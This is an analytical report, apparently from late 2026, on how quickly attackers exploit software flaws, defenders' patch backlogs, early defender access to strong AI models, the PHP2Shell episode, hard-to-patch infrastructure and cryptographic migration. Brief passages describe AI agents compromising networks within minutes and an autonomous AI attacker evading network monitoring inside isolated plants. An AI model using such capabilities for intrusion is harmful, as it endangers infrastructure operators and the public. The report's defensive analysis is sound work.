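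### How soon attacks begin

Published estimates of time-to-exploit differ widely. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, is at one extreme. Its annual report puts the average for 2025 at minus seven days, according to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), so attacks came on average a week before the patch or disclosure. Google's figure for 2018 was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

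The vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck reports a much longer median time of 80 days between a vulnerability's publication and the first evidence of its exploitation, down from 120 days in 2025. The 80-day figure comes from *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), which covers 495 vulnerabilities for which such evidence first appeared in the first half of 2026. The security company Rapid7 reports an average of three days for the third quarter of 2026, with 71% of exploitation starting within a week, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026).

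| Data | What it covers | Time from disclosure or patch to first known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Exploited flaws in 2025 | Mean of −7 days |
| VulnCheck | 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in January–June 2026 | Median of 80 days |
| Rapid7 | 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity, July–September 2026 | "Average" of 3 days |

Most of the disagreement comes from which vulnerabilities each company counts. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) includes old flaws that attackers have only recently begun to exploit. Of its 495 cases, 116 had evidence of exploitation by the day the flaw was published, 75 between one and 31 days later, 156 later in the first year and 148 after more than a year. A third of the cases involved systems for managing websites, many of them WordPress plug-ins, which large companies may hardly notice.

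Rapid7's sample must be very different. A single two-year-old vulnerability among its 43 would have added 17 days to the mean, so Rapid7 either leaves out old vulnerabilities or uses "average" to mean the median.

The choice between mean and median matters just as much within one dataset. The mean of VulnCheck's figures would be far above 80 days, because the 55 flaws that were more than four years old would alone add over 160 days to it. Attacks before disclosure lower the mean. Suppose attackers exploit seven flaws 20 days before the patch and three flaws 20 days after it. The mean is minus eight days, yet anyone who patches within two weeks is safe from the first attacks on the last three.

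Mandiant's negative average therefore does not mean that attackers always act first. The average also drops when zero-days make up more of the sample, so the fall from 63 days does not by itself show how much faster people write exploits. Zero-days made up about three quarters of the exploited vulnerabilities Google counted in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counts an average of 10.5 a month, eight of them zero-days, according to Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. By contrast, only 29% of VulnCheck's cases for the same year had evidence of exploitation by the day of publication.

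VulnCheck's share has also moved up and down without a clear trend. It was 23.6% in 2024 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026*) and back near that level, at 23.4%, in the first half of 2026.

### Comparing the two clocks for the flaws that attackers use

As far as anyone knows, attackers never exploit most published vulnerabilities. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck recorded about 1.4 newly exploited vulnerabilities for every 100 newly published ones. The share that attackers eventually exploit may be higher, because some attacks go undetected and attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws. An organisation loses nothing by taking a year to fix a flaw that nobody ever exploits, so the time it takes to patch everything is a poor measure of the danger it faces.

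Qualys studied 52 vulnerabilities that attackers had already weaponised and found that organisations fixed 88% of them more slowly than attackers exploited them, according to a summary on daily.dev. One of the 52 was Spring4Shell, a flaw in a toolkit for building business software. Attackers used it two days before its disclosure, and companies took 266 days on average to fix it. Because Qualys chose flaws that were already weaponised, the 88% figure doesn't apply to newly published flaws in general.

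In about 23% of VulnCheck's cases, attacks had begun by the day of publication, so even installing the fix instantly would have been too late for the first victims. In 15%, attacks began within the next month, when patching a few days sooner or later could decide who was exposed. In the other 61%, the first known attack came more than a month after publication. Organisations with a fairly ordinary patching routine would have installed the fix before those attacks began, and the victims were those that had still not finished.

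Few defenders act before there is news of an attack. Qualys found that in 2025 organisations had patched only 12% of cases before CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws. Nappa's study a decade earlier found a similar figure, 14%, though it covered desktop programs rather than organisations' machines. The comparison is slightly unfair to the defenders of 2025, because CISA sometimes lists a flaw before they have had a real chance to patch it.

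A particular organisation is also rarely the first to be attacked. In 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server before there was a patch, and Mandiant saw three more join in afterwards. Patching quickly still gave some protection from the later groups. But AI agents can shorten the time between the first attack and the mass attack, as the PaperCut campaign showed. Patching late may not be enough either, because a patch fixes the flaw without removing an intruder who is already inside. When attackers were exploiting Citrix's NetScaler devices in September 2026, Mandiant's chief technology officer advised customers to look for signs of a break-in before installing the update.

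Defenders could patch far more slowly overall if they knew which flaws attackers would exploit. CISA's current directive is an attempt to sort flaws by evidence of exploitation, how easily an attacker could automate the attack, the damage it could do and whether the system is open to the internet. For the worst combinations of these factors, it recommends patching within three days, a target most organisations in Verizon's data would miss.

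### The rise in 2026

This sorting has become harder because there are many more vulnerabilities to sort. Google counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. The ones it rates as high-risk rose from 131 to 350 a month but still made up only 3% of the total (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). Recorded Future's *August 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) identified 73 vulnerabilities as urgent that month, 14% fewer than in July. To find those few, someone still has to look through the other ten thousand or trust a tool to do it.

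Exploitation has grown too, though analysts disagree about how much. In Google's data, the number of vulnerabilities exploited rose by about 70%, from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Flaws that already had a patch account for most of the increase, rising from two or three a month to about seven. Google suspects that attackers are using AI to analyse patches. In one case, an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the finding becoming public, and five more followed within the week.

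Google describes the growth in zero-days from eight a month to 11 as marginal, which perhaps understates it. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) put the annual number between 60 and 100 in each recent year, and 11 a month would make more than 130. The August count was 22, although one month is weak evidence of a trend.

Garrity is much more sceptical and concludes that the evidence so far does not justify the hype about AI-assisted discovery. VulnCheck recorded 10% more newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of published vulnerabilities grew by 45%. Attackers exploited around 200 within a month of publication, about as many as in the two previous years. Of 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had found with AI's help, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, which is close to the usual rate.

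Rapid7's evidence is mixed. Rapid7 (2026) announced that, in the second quarter, disclosures of severe vulnerabilities had doubled in a year and that newly exploited vulnerabilities had risen by as much as 40%. But in October, its head of threat intelligence said that AI had caused an explosion in discovery and that a matching explosion in exploitation "hasn't materialized". Only 8% of the threat reports the company tracked mentioned AI as a working part of an attack.

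These findings are largely compatible. Disclosures have doubled, while exploitation has risen by between 10% and about 70%, depending on the source. A company deciding what to patch this week may therefore see only a few more emergencies among a much larger number of disclosed vulnerabilities. But all of these counts stop by September, before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. They are good evidence that the spring's jump in frontier AI capability did not cause an immediate surge in attacks, but they don't show what happens once everyone has a model that strong.

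### Automatic updates and the slow tail

Many consumer devices escape most of these delays because the developer installs the patch. Automatic updating protected Windows users from WannaCry, and in Nappa's study, programs that updated themselves were patched much faster. Browsers have cut the delay most. Google reported in 2023 that Chrome fixes had once taken 35 days on average to get from the public source code to users. Fortnightly updates cut this to about 15 days, and Google then moved to weekly ones. Phones can get fixes nearly as fast when one company controls both the hardware and the software, as Apple does, whereas many Android fixes have to pass through a chip maker and a phone maker.

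But automatic updates can only install released patches. Lee's exploits worked against Firefox, which also updates itself, because attackers could see the fixes before users received them. Google Project Zero says its list of fix times now includes a column for the first known user device to receive protection. This is a better endpoint than the day a developer marks a flaw as fixed, but it doesn't show when the remaining devices are protected.

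The approach also works best where machines are alike and a failed update does little harm. Most of the systems that are slowest to get fixes probably meet neither condition. Flaws such as Spring4Shell linger because the faulty component is built into many other programs, and a company may have to wait for each supplier to update its own program.

Devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, are a particular worry because they face the internet by design and restarting one can cut off a whole office. Flaws in them accounted for 14% of the exploited vulnerabilities in Google's 2026 data. Verizon's 2025 study featured 17 such flaws, according to Tenable (2025), a security company that contributed data to it.

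Qualys estimates that 9% of cases involving known exploited flaws, or about 47 million, have no prospect of a fix soon. Some involve equipment that cannot be patched. Verizon found that nearly half of the flaws in CISA's catalogue are under almost continuous attack, and four fifths of those date from before 2024. Attackers can break into unpatched machines with existing exploits and do not need a frontier model.

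## What defenders did with early access to stronger models in 2026

Slow patching would matter less if defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers knew about them. To do that, defenders need a capability that attackers don't yet have. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give them this head start with Claude Mythos Preview. It believed that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model, so it kept the model from the public and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. These partners searched their own products for vulnerabilities while Anthropic searched open-source software.

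### Who got access, and for how long

About 50 partners, including Cisco, Cloudflare and at least one bank, took part in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May. Anthropic started with organisations whose software many others depend on, since a fix from Cisco can protect customers who never had access to the model. After a month the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare found 400 of those, along with 1,600 less severe bugs.

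Defenders had a head start of at most four months before other people could pay to use a comparable model, and about seven months before attackers could run one without safeguards. These figures hold only if no government or rival laboratory already had such a model in private.

Glasswing is one version of "differential access", which Shaun Ee, Chris Covino and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). Under this approach, developers control who can use an AI system's hacking abilities so as to favour defenders. They recommend spreading low-risk abilities widely, limiting riskier ones to vetted users, and denying almost everyone the most dangerous ones. They argue that some defenders should get early access even to the most dangerous abilities, so that they can prepare for attackers gaining the same abilities.

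OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, is meant for many more people. OpenAI verifies users' identities and relaxes restrictions on security work for those who pass. In April it planned to extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is a similar scheme for its public models. A wide scheme can reach people whom a list of 50 important organisations leaves out, such as the lone security engineer at a regional hospital. But it also creates more accounts that attackers could steal or get by lying.

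### From candidate to patch

The best public record of what the head start achieved covers open-source software. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dashboard that tracks vulnerabilities from discovery to patch. A Claude model produces a candidate vulnerability, then one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges its severity and writes a report for the program's maintainers, the people who look after its code. Anthropic sends some candidates to maintainers without this check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. The maintainers then have to assess the report, write a patch and release it.

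By 2 November 2026 the models had produced 37,966 candidates. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports and responded to 3,635. As far as Anthropic knew, they had patched 629.

Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports had gone through outside review, and the other 3,225 went directly to maintainers. That leaves more than 4,100 confirmed findings that had not gone out as reviewed reports. Some were duplicates of bugs already reported, but Anthropic says many others were waiting because it and the firms lacked the capacity to report them.

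| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Patched share of reports | 6% | 12% |

In the 164 days between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three patches a day. The patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled. At three patches a day, clearing the November backlog would take almost four years, even if no new reports arrived.

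### What the count leaves out

The 12% figure understates how quickly maintainers patch, partly because many of the reports were new. If the reports had arrived at an even pace, about 1,900 of the 5,087 would still have been within the usual 90-day deadline on 2 November. But even if all 629 patches were for older reports, about four fifths of those reports would still have had no patch.

Minor bugs also lower the share. In May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws of high or critical severity, or 14%. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 22 patches for 1,066 less serious reports, or 2%. Maintainers seem to have worked on the dangerous flaws first.

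The count misses some fixes because maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to use Claude to search the code for the change. Some of the direct reports are also false alarms, which need no patch. Nobody has checked the direct reports as a group, but if they were as reliable as the reviewed ones, about 6% of them, or some 190, would be wrong, too few to change the overall result much.

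Anthropic also reports that a severe bug takes two weeks to patch on average, which is hard to reconcile with 14% patched after several weeks of reporting. The average probably covers only the bugs that maintainers had already patched, which are the ones fixed quickly, and leaves out a flaw that has waited four months for a patch.

The dashboard's largest omission is the partners' own products, since it includes neither the ten thousand severe flaws that partners found nor the fixes for them. It is therefore a poor measure of Glasswing as a whole, because it tracks the part of the work that depended most on people outside the programme. It also overstates progress in one respect, because it counts patches that maintainers have released, whether or not anyone has installed them.

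### Why Mozilla was so much faster

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. That one browser release contained over 40% as many fixes as Anthropic could count across all 680 projects by November.

Mozilla was searching its own program, so its engineers could check a finding, write the fix and test it without first persuading a stranger that the problem was real. Fixing security bugs is also part of their job. Many of the maintainers who receive Anthropic's reports are volunteers, though the list of projects also includes Firecracker, which Amazon develops, and one of Mozilla's own security libraries. Public source code doesn't explain the difference, because Firefox is open source too.

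Anthropic draws the same contrast with Claude Security, which lets companies scan their code and get suggested fixes. In its first three weeks, users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on sale. That is about 100 a day, compared with three a day for the open-source reports. Anthropic does not give the severity of the 2,100 flaws, and many were probably minor. Still, a weaker model used by people who could change the code themselves seems to have produced far more fixes than a stronger one whose findings had to be reported to someone else.

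Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. They were already dealing with a large number of poor AI-written bug reports from other people. Reporting a flaw that already exists can still add risk, because the report starts a countdown to publication. A volunteer who gets 30 reports and can fix ten before the deadline may end up with 20 flaws that are public and unpatched. Sending the worst ten first would be safer, as long as no attacker finds the others in the meantime.

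That proviso gets weaker as capable models spread. By the time open-weight models had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview, nearly 4,500 reported flaws still had no known patch. Attackers with such a model could find some of the same flaws by running it on the same code, without stealing the reports.

Anthropic has responded with money and tools as well as reports. It has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project, to help maintainers process the reports they receive. This addresses the right bottleneck, although the patch rate up to November gives no sign that it had eased much.

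### Doubts about the findings

The most detailed outside check is *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), published when the project was almost five months old. Anthropic keeps a ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. Each entry starts as a cryptographic fingerprint, which reveals nothing about the finding but lets Anthropic prove later what it had found. Garrity, of VulnCheck, counted 2,736 entries when the models had produced 26,153 candidates.

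Of those entries, 202 were fixed, 2,096 were reported but not confirmed as fixed, 191 were not yet reported, and 247 were withdrawn or duplicates. Garrity concludes that maintainers had fixed only 0.8% of all findings. The arithmetic is right, but the denominator is mostly candidates that nobody had sent to a maintainer. The figure therefore measures the share of all candidates that ended in a confirmed fix, and is weak evidence of how maintainers handle the reports they receive.

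Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws at the time, more than twice the ledger's 202. Much of the gap could be because Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, and normally waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing a flaw's details. If the ledger marks flaws as fixed only when their details are published, that delay would account for about 145 of the 219 missing fixes, at about three patches a day. Anthropic's lists also gave different counts of the public identifiers its findings had received (70 and 82 for the most common type). Neither the bulk updates nor the delay explains that discrepancy, which looks like careless bookkeeping.

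The audit also provides a midpoint between May and November. Patches came at about three a day both before and after it, while reports rose from about nine a day to about 40, if the ledger was anywhere near complete. Some of the newer reports will lead to patches later, but the patch rate had barely changed by November, when it should have begun to rise if maintainers had had time to spare.

Garrity's criticism of the severity ratings is harder to answer. Among findings with both ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers had rated only 51.3% that severe. In May, the outside firms had confirmed the severity of 62% of the findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. Overstated ratings waste the time of maintainers, who use severity to decide what to fix first. Garrity also cites the experience of cURL's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, who received five findings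 from Mythos. Three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability.

The one result from cURL is consistent with a 94% confirmation rate, because the rate is an average over hundreds of projects and cURL's code is unusually well inspected. The outside firms also judge whether a bug is real without knowing everything the maintainer knows, such as whether an attacker could ever reach that part of the program.

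In April, Bruce Schneier, a veteran writer on computer security, described the launch as largely a publicity exercise and noted that cheaper public models could find some of the same flaws. He did think that defenders had an advantage for the time being, since finding a flaw in order to fix it is easier than finding it and building an attack, but he expected that advantage to shrink as strong models spread. This has mostly proved right so far, except that fixing flaws has been the hard part for anyone who doesn't own the code.

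### Black October

The number of disclosures became an emergency in October 2026. Microsoft's monthly release on 13 October fixed a record 1,413 vulnerabilities, one of which attackers were already using (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*). "Black October" followed a week later.

The label covers both attacks and flaws that nobody had yet used successfully. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) lists critical flaws in PHP and the software development platform GitLab, breaches involving cloud hosting and digital certificates, and a compromise of the update servers for the backup program AOMEI Backupper between April and July. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) adds leaks of public-school data and break-ins at public companies.

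The PHP flaws, which security firms named PHP2Shell, caused the most alarm. About 70% of websites whose server-side language is known run on PHP, and the two flaws could let an outsider take over a server without logging in. They had gone unnoticed for more than a decade. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a key role in finding them.

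Details of the flaws and a demonstration exploit leaked on 20 October, before the fix was released, according to CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026). The plan was presumably to publish the flaws and the fix together. At 10:13 UTC on 21 October, CrowdSec, which runs a network of web firewalls, released a "virtual patch", a rule that blocks the attack before it reaches the vulnerable program. The rule stopped its first attempt 24 minutes later. PHP's developers released the fix at 14:00, and dozens of websites in the US, Britain and elsewhere went offline temporarily so that their operators could install it.

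Attacks began before the fix, but observers report different start times. CrowdSec first saw them less than three and a half hours before the fix, while Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts 12 hours before it. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, gives 17 October, four days before the fix. These reports don't contradict each other, because each company sees only the traffic that reaches its own sensors. If the earliest date is right, somebody outside the group fixing the flaws knew about them three days before the leak.

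CrowdSec's records also show how quickly attackers can change targets. On the morning after the fix, 405 more addresses began trying the flaws within five hours. Nearly three quarters of them had recently attacked another flaw, React2Shell, which suggests that somebody had redirected an existing fleet of machines. The fleet did not return, and by the weekend about 130 new addresses a day were trying the flaws. Half of the 1,187 addresses seen over five days sent only one request, although a working attack needs several.

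Little damage followed. CrowdSec knew of no publicly confirmed break-in through PHP2Shell by 26 October. *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) had found none three days earlier, although the operators of a large network of hijacked devices were by then trying to break in. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* appears consistent with this, because Adrian Sanabria, who writes a security newsletter, reported in the second week that the evidence of exploitation came from decoy servers and that there was still no sign of a real breach.

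### Did the head start help?

OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, frontier AI found the PHP flaws before attackers did. This is the best argument for giving defenders strong models first, because the early discovery let PHP's developers publish a fix the day after the leak instead of just starting work on one. If an attacker with a similar model had found the flaws first, website owners might have learned of them from break-ins.

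But the fix arrived after the first attempts, and mass break-ins were avoided mainly because the flaws were hard to exploit. The public exploits did not work on a standard PHP installation. The security firms Calif and Trail of Bits apparently had working ones and kept them private. "We lucked out", Sanabria said, adding that it was probably a matter of time before somebody repeated the firms' success. CrowdSec warned that one reliable public exploit would leave every unpatched server open to attack at once.

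The episode is weaker evidence about Glasswing, because OpenAI's model found the flaws. A quiet autumn could also mean either that defenders used their months of early access to remove many of the flaws attackers would have found, or that few attackers were ready to use such models and not much would have happened anyway. To tell which, we would want to know how often attackers break in through flaws that defenders had already found. The fingerprints in Anthropic's ledger could help. If an attacker uses one of those flaws next spring, Anthropic can prove that it already knew about the flaw, and outsiders can work out how long the fix took.

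Rushed patching is expensive and may cause outages. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to deal with bugs that Mythos had found. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week, and Hendrix and Faler suspect that hurried patches caused them. Faster patching with less testing would be expected to produce such a cluster, though this does not prove that patches were the cause. An organisation whose patches have just broken its own systems may well patch more slowly next time.

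The flood of AI-prompted patches may not last. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, saw signs in November that it had peaked. Old programs contain a finite number of flaws, so fewer should remain as developers fix them, unless new code adds flaws faster. But publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November, more than double the 2025 total.

Some machines that run PHP will get little benefit from this work. PHP's developers issued fixes for versions 8.2 and later. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that version 8.1 and everything older gets no official fix. Owners of machines running those versions have to upgrade, which can break a website written for the old version, or find protection elsewhere. PHP also runs on office appliances, storage devices and home routers, some more than ten years old, whose owners may not know it is there.

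## Power, water, hospitals and old cryptography: systems that are slow to replace

The owner of a hospital scanner or a pump controller often can't upgrade its software, while someone who runs an old version of PHP can, even if they have to repair a website afterwards. Operational technology is the engineers' term for computers that control physical equipment. People buy these computers as part of a machine and expect them to last as long as the machine does.

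In September 2022 the FBI warned that medical hardware often stays in use for 10 to 30 years, while manufacturers decide how long to support the software, sometimes for only a few months. The FBI also cited a security company's estimate that 53% of the connected devices in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities.

Even a supported device can be hard to patch. A treatment plant supplies water at all hours, so restarting the controller of its only large pump interrupts the supply. If the plant shuts down for maintenance once a year, a patch that is ready at a random moment waits six months on average. The manufacturer also has to check that the machine still works safely with the patch. This testing takes time even when no regulator has to approve the change, and the US Food and Drug Administration says that it usually doesn't need to approve changes made only to improve a medical device's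 security. If the manufacturer has gone out of business, there may be nobody left to do the testing.

### A hospital scanner during WannaCry

Suppose a hospital had acted on the day NHS Digital first told hospitals to install the patch against WannaCry. To protect its MRI scanner, its IT staff would have had to discover that the scanner contained a Windows computer, which a list of office PCs might not show, and then ask the vendor to install the patch.

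If the scanner ran Windows XP, no patch was available before the attack unless somebody had paid Microsoft for special support. Even with a patch, the vendor would have had to test it with the scanner's software and send an engineer, and the hospital would have had to cancel a few hours of scans. Most of this delay was outside the hospital's control.

The National Audit Office found that organisations could have guarded against infection by managing their internet-facing firewalls, whether or not they had patched. A network engineer can often change a firewall rule in an afternoon, without touching the scanner or asking its vendor.

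### Substitutes for patching

Network separation limits which machines can reach a vulnerable one, and its simplest form is a set of firewall rules. Dividing up a whole plant's network takes much longer, probably months, because somebody has to work out which machines need to communicate, and a mistake can stop production. Separation also leaves the vulnerability in place, so an attacker who takes over a permitted machine, such as an engineer's laptop, can still exploit it.

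Some plants have no connection to outside networks, but this does not fully protect them. The Stuxnet worm sabotaged an isolated Iranian nuclear facility. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a study for the Center for a New American Security, explains that Stuxnet had to work with almost no outside communication, so building it took years of intelligence gathering and custom engineering. A sufficiently adaptable AI system could work out what to do once inside, so attackers would need far less preparation.

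That would remove much of the protection isolation gives, since isolation works largely by making attacks laborious. But an AI agent in an isolated plant can't connect to a model running elsewhere, and the strongest open-weight models need more than a terabyte of memory, which no pump controller has, so the attacker would need a small model that was good enough. Small models are improving, so this obstacle may be temporary.

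Operators can also watch for intruders. Monitoring equipment that only copies network traffic can be installed without a shutdown, perhaps within weeks, but it doesn't block anything. It works best when attackers have to communicate with the machines they have taken over. The Russian operators who cut off electricity in Ukraine controlled the grid's systems remotely, and Withers notes that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon sent commands as it moved through American infrastructure networks. An autonomous AI attacker would send fewer such signals. Staff also have to respond to alerts in time. The agents in the PaperCut campaign sometimes gained full control of a network in five minutes, which is too fast for a small utility whose only security specialist is off duty.

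If prevention fails, staff may be able to run the equipment by hand. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, crews restored power within hours by going to substations and closing the breakers manually. In November 2023, attackers took over a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. CISA reported that the authority switched to manual operation and that there was no known risk to the drinking water. The attackers probably got in because the controller was connected to the internet and had a weak password. Fixing those two problems was most urgent and didn't require a patch.

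A plant can switch to manual operation quickly if it still has hand controls and people who know how to use them. Otherwise, restoring that ability can take years, because the owner has to buy equipment and train staff. Manual operation would also be much harder to sustain if attackers hit many plants at once, since neighbouring utilities could not lend each other crews.

### How the web retired short RSA keys

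Cryptography is even slower to replace, because the machines at both ends of a connection have to change. It also protects software updates. A manufacturer signs each update with a secret key, and the device accepts the update only if the signature matches a public key stored inside it. In RSA, a widely used method, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who can factor that product into the two primes can work out the secret key and forge signatures.

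Longer keys are harder to factor, so standards bodies retire the shorter ones as computers improve. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) originally expected government users to give up 1024-bit RSA keys by the end of 2010, then allowed them until the end of 2013. The web moved away from 1024-bit keys at around the same time. McPherrin (2026) explains in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* that websites now use keys of at least 2048 bits.

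In March 1999 the Netscape browser shipped with a 512-bit key belonging to a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. Researchers factored another 512-bit number later that year, showing that keys of this size could be broken, but Netscape did not remove the key until 2002. For about three years, anyone who could factor the key in the same way could have impersonated secure websites to Netscape's users.

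The 1024-bit keys had a much larger margin. According to Gudipati's *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026), Eric Lu broke the public factoring record, which had stood since February 2020, by factoring the 862-bit challenge number RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number, whose two primes he published in *RSA-896* (2026).

Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026) reports that it ran on up to 2,048 otherwise idle GPUs and did not use a faster algorithm. AI's contribution was therefore to the programming, which let Weis use idle hardware.

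We can estimate what the result means for longer keys. With the best known method for ordinary computers, the work needed to factor a number N grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, a 1024-bit number is about 30 times as hard to factor as RSA-896. It would take around 900 GPU-years, or a little over five months on 2,048 GPUs running constantly. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $16 million. The cost could well be higher, because one stage of the calculation is hard to divide among many machines. Still, the estimate supports Weis's view that 1024-bit keys are vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre GPUs. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November the agents found ways to make attacks on such keys cheaper.

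A 2048-bit key is about 35 billion times as hard to factor as RSA-896, according to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?*. Factoring one would take roughly a trillion GPU-years, so the September record is no threat to today's websites. The web finished moving off 1024-bit keys more than a decade before anyone publicly came close to factoring one. The remaining danger is to old devices that still trust 1024-bit keys, and some owners won't know that their devices do.

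### The move to post-quantum cryptography

Governments now want to replace RSA altogether, along with its main alternative, elliptic-curve cryptography, because a large quantum computer could break both. In August 2024 NIST published the first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that should be hard even for quantum computers.

In June 2026 a US executive order set deadlines for federal agencies to move to post-quantum cryptography. Agencies must protect key exchange on their most important systems by 2030 and digital signatures by 2031, then finish the whole migration by 2035 (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Key exchange is the step in which two computers agree on a secret key for their conversation. NIST published a planning roadmap only in October 2026 (Dille, 2026, *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards*).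 The National Security Agency (NSA) has separate rules for national security systems, with a deadline of 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

Uptake is very uneven. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reported in October 2025 that post-quantum key exchange protected more than half of the human traffic it handled. In *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026), the head of the security company Artemis says that 95% of its customers' certificates still use 2048-bit RSA and none are post-quantum. Artemis's customers may not be typical, but we would expect a gap like this, because a few browser makers and hosting companies can switch key exchange for most people through automatic updates, while replacing certificates also involves the authorities that issue them and every program that checks them.

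Devices with keys set at the factory are harder still to update. gHale quotes Keenan Skelly, who runs the company Divergent Labs, as saying that owners will have to replace laptops, routers, firewalls and badge readers of this kind, and that most have not budgeted for it. Some older devices also lack the memory for the new methods. A signature under one of NIST's main standards is at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 256 for 2048-bit RSA. If somebody learned to forge the old signatures, they could send a device with a factory-set key a malicious update that it would accept. The manufacturer might be unable to fix this with another update, because the device would still accept updates signed with the old key.

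The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple test for whether a migration will finish in time. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration takes, and z the number of years until somebody can break the old cryptography. If

x + y > z,

some data will become readable while it still matters. The reason is that an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, and the NSA says adversaries are already doing so. Take a medical record that must stay private for 20 years, held by an organisation that finishes its migration in 2035. The old cryptography would have to survive until 2055.

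Until recently, most estimates of z were forecasts about quantum computers, but AI could now shorten z too. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies have not published the methods or named the affected algorithms.

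Outsiders disagree about how serious this is. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda infers from the NSA's guidance that common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA might still serve as a stopgap (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). But Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance contains no statement that any algorithm is broken. Experts interviewed by Geller saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, although they too wanted businesses to move quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). The joint statement, which came after these assessments, establishes that the weaknesses are real, but not how practical an attack would be.

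The two companies seem to take the matter seriously, since they had expected their migrations to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. If they succeed, a well-funded owner that controls its own software can complete in months a migration that federal agencies have nine years to finish. Most hospitals and utilities are in a much weaker position because they depend on suppliers for nearly every step.

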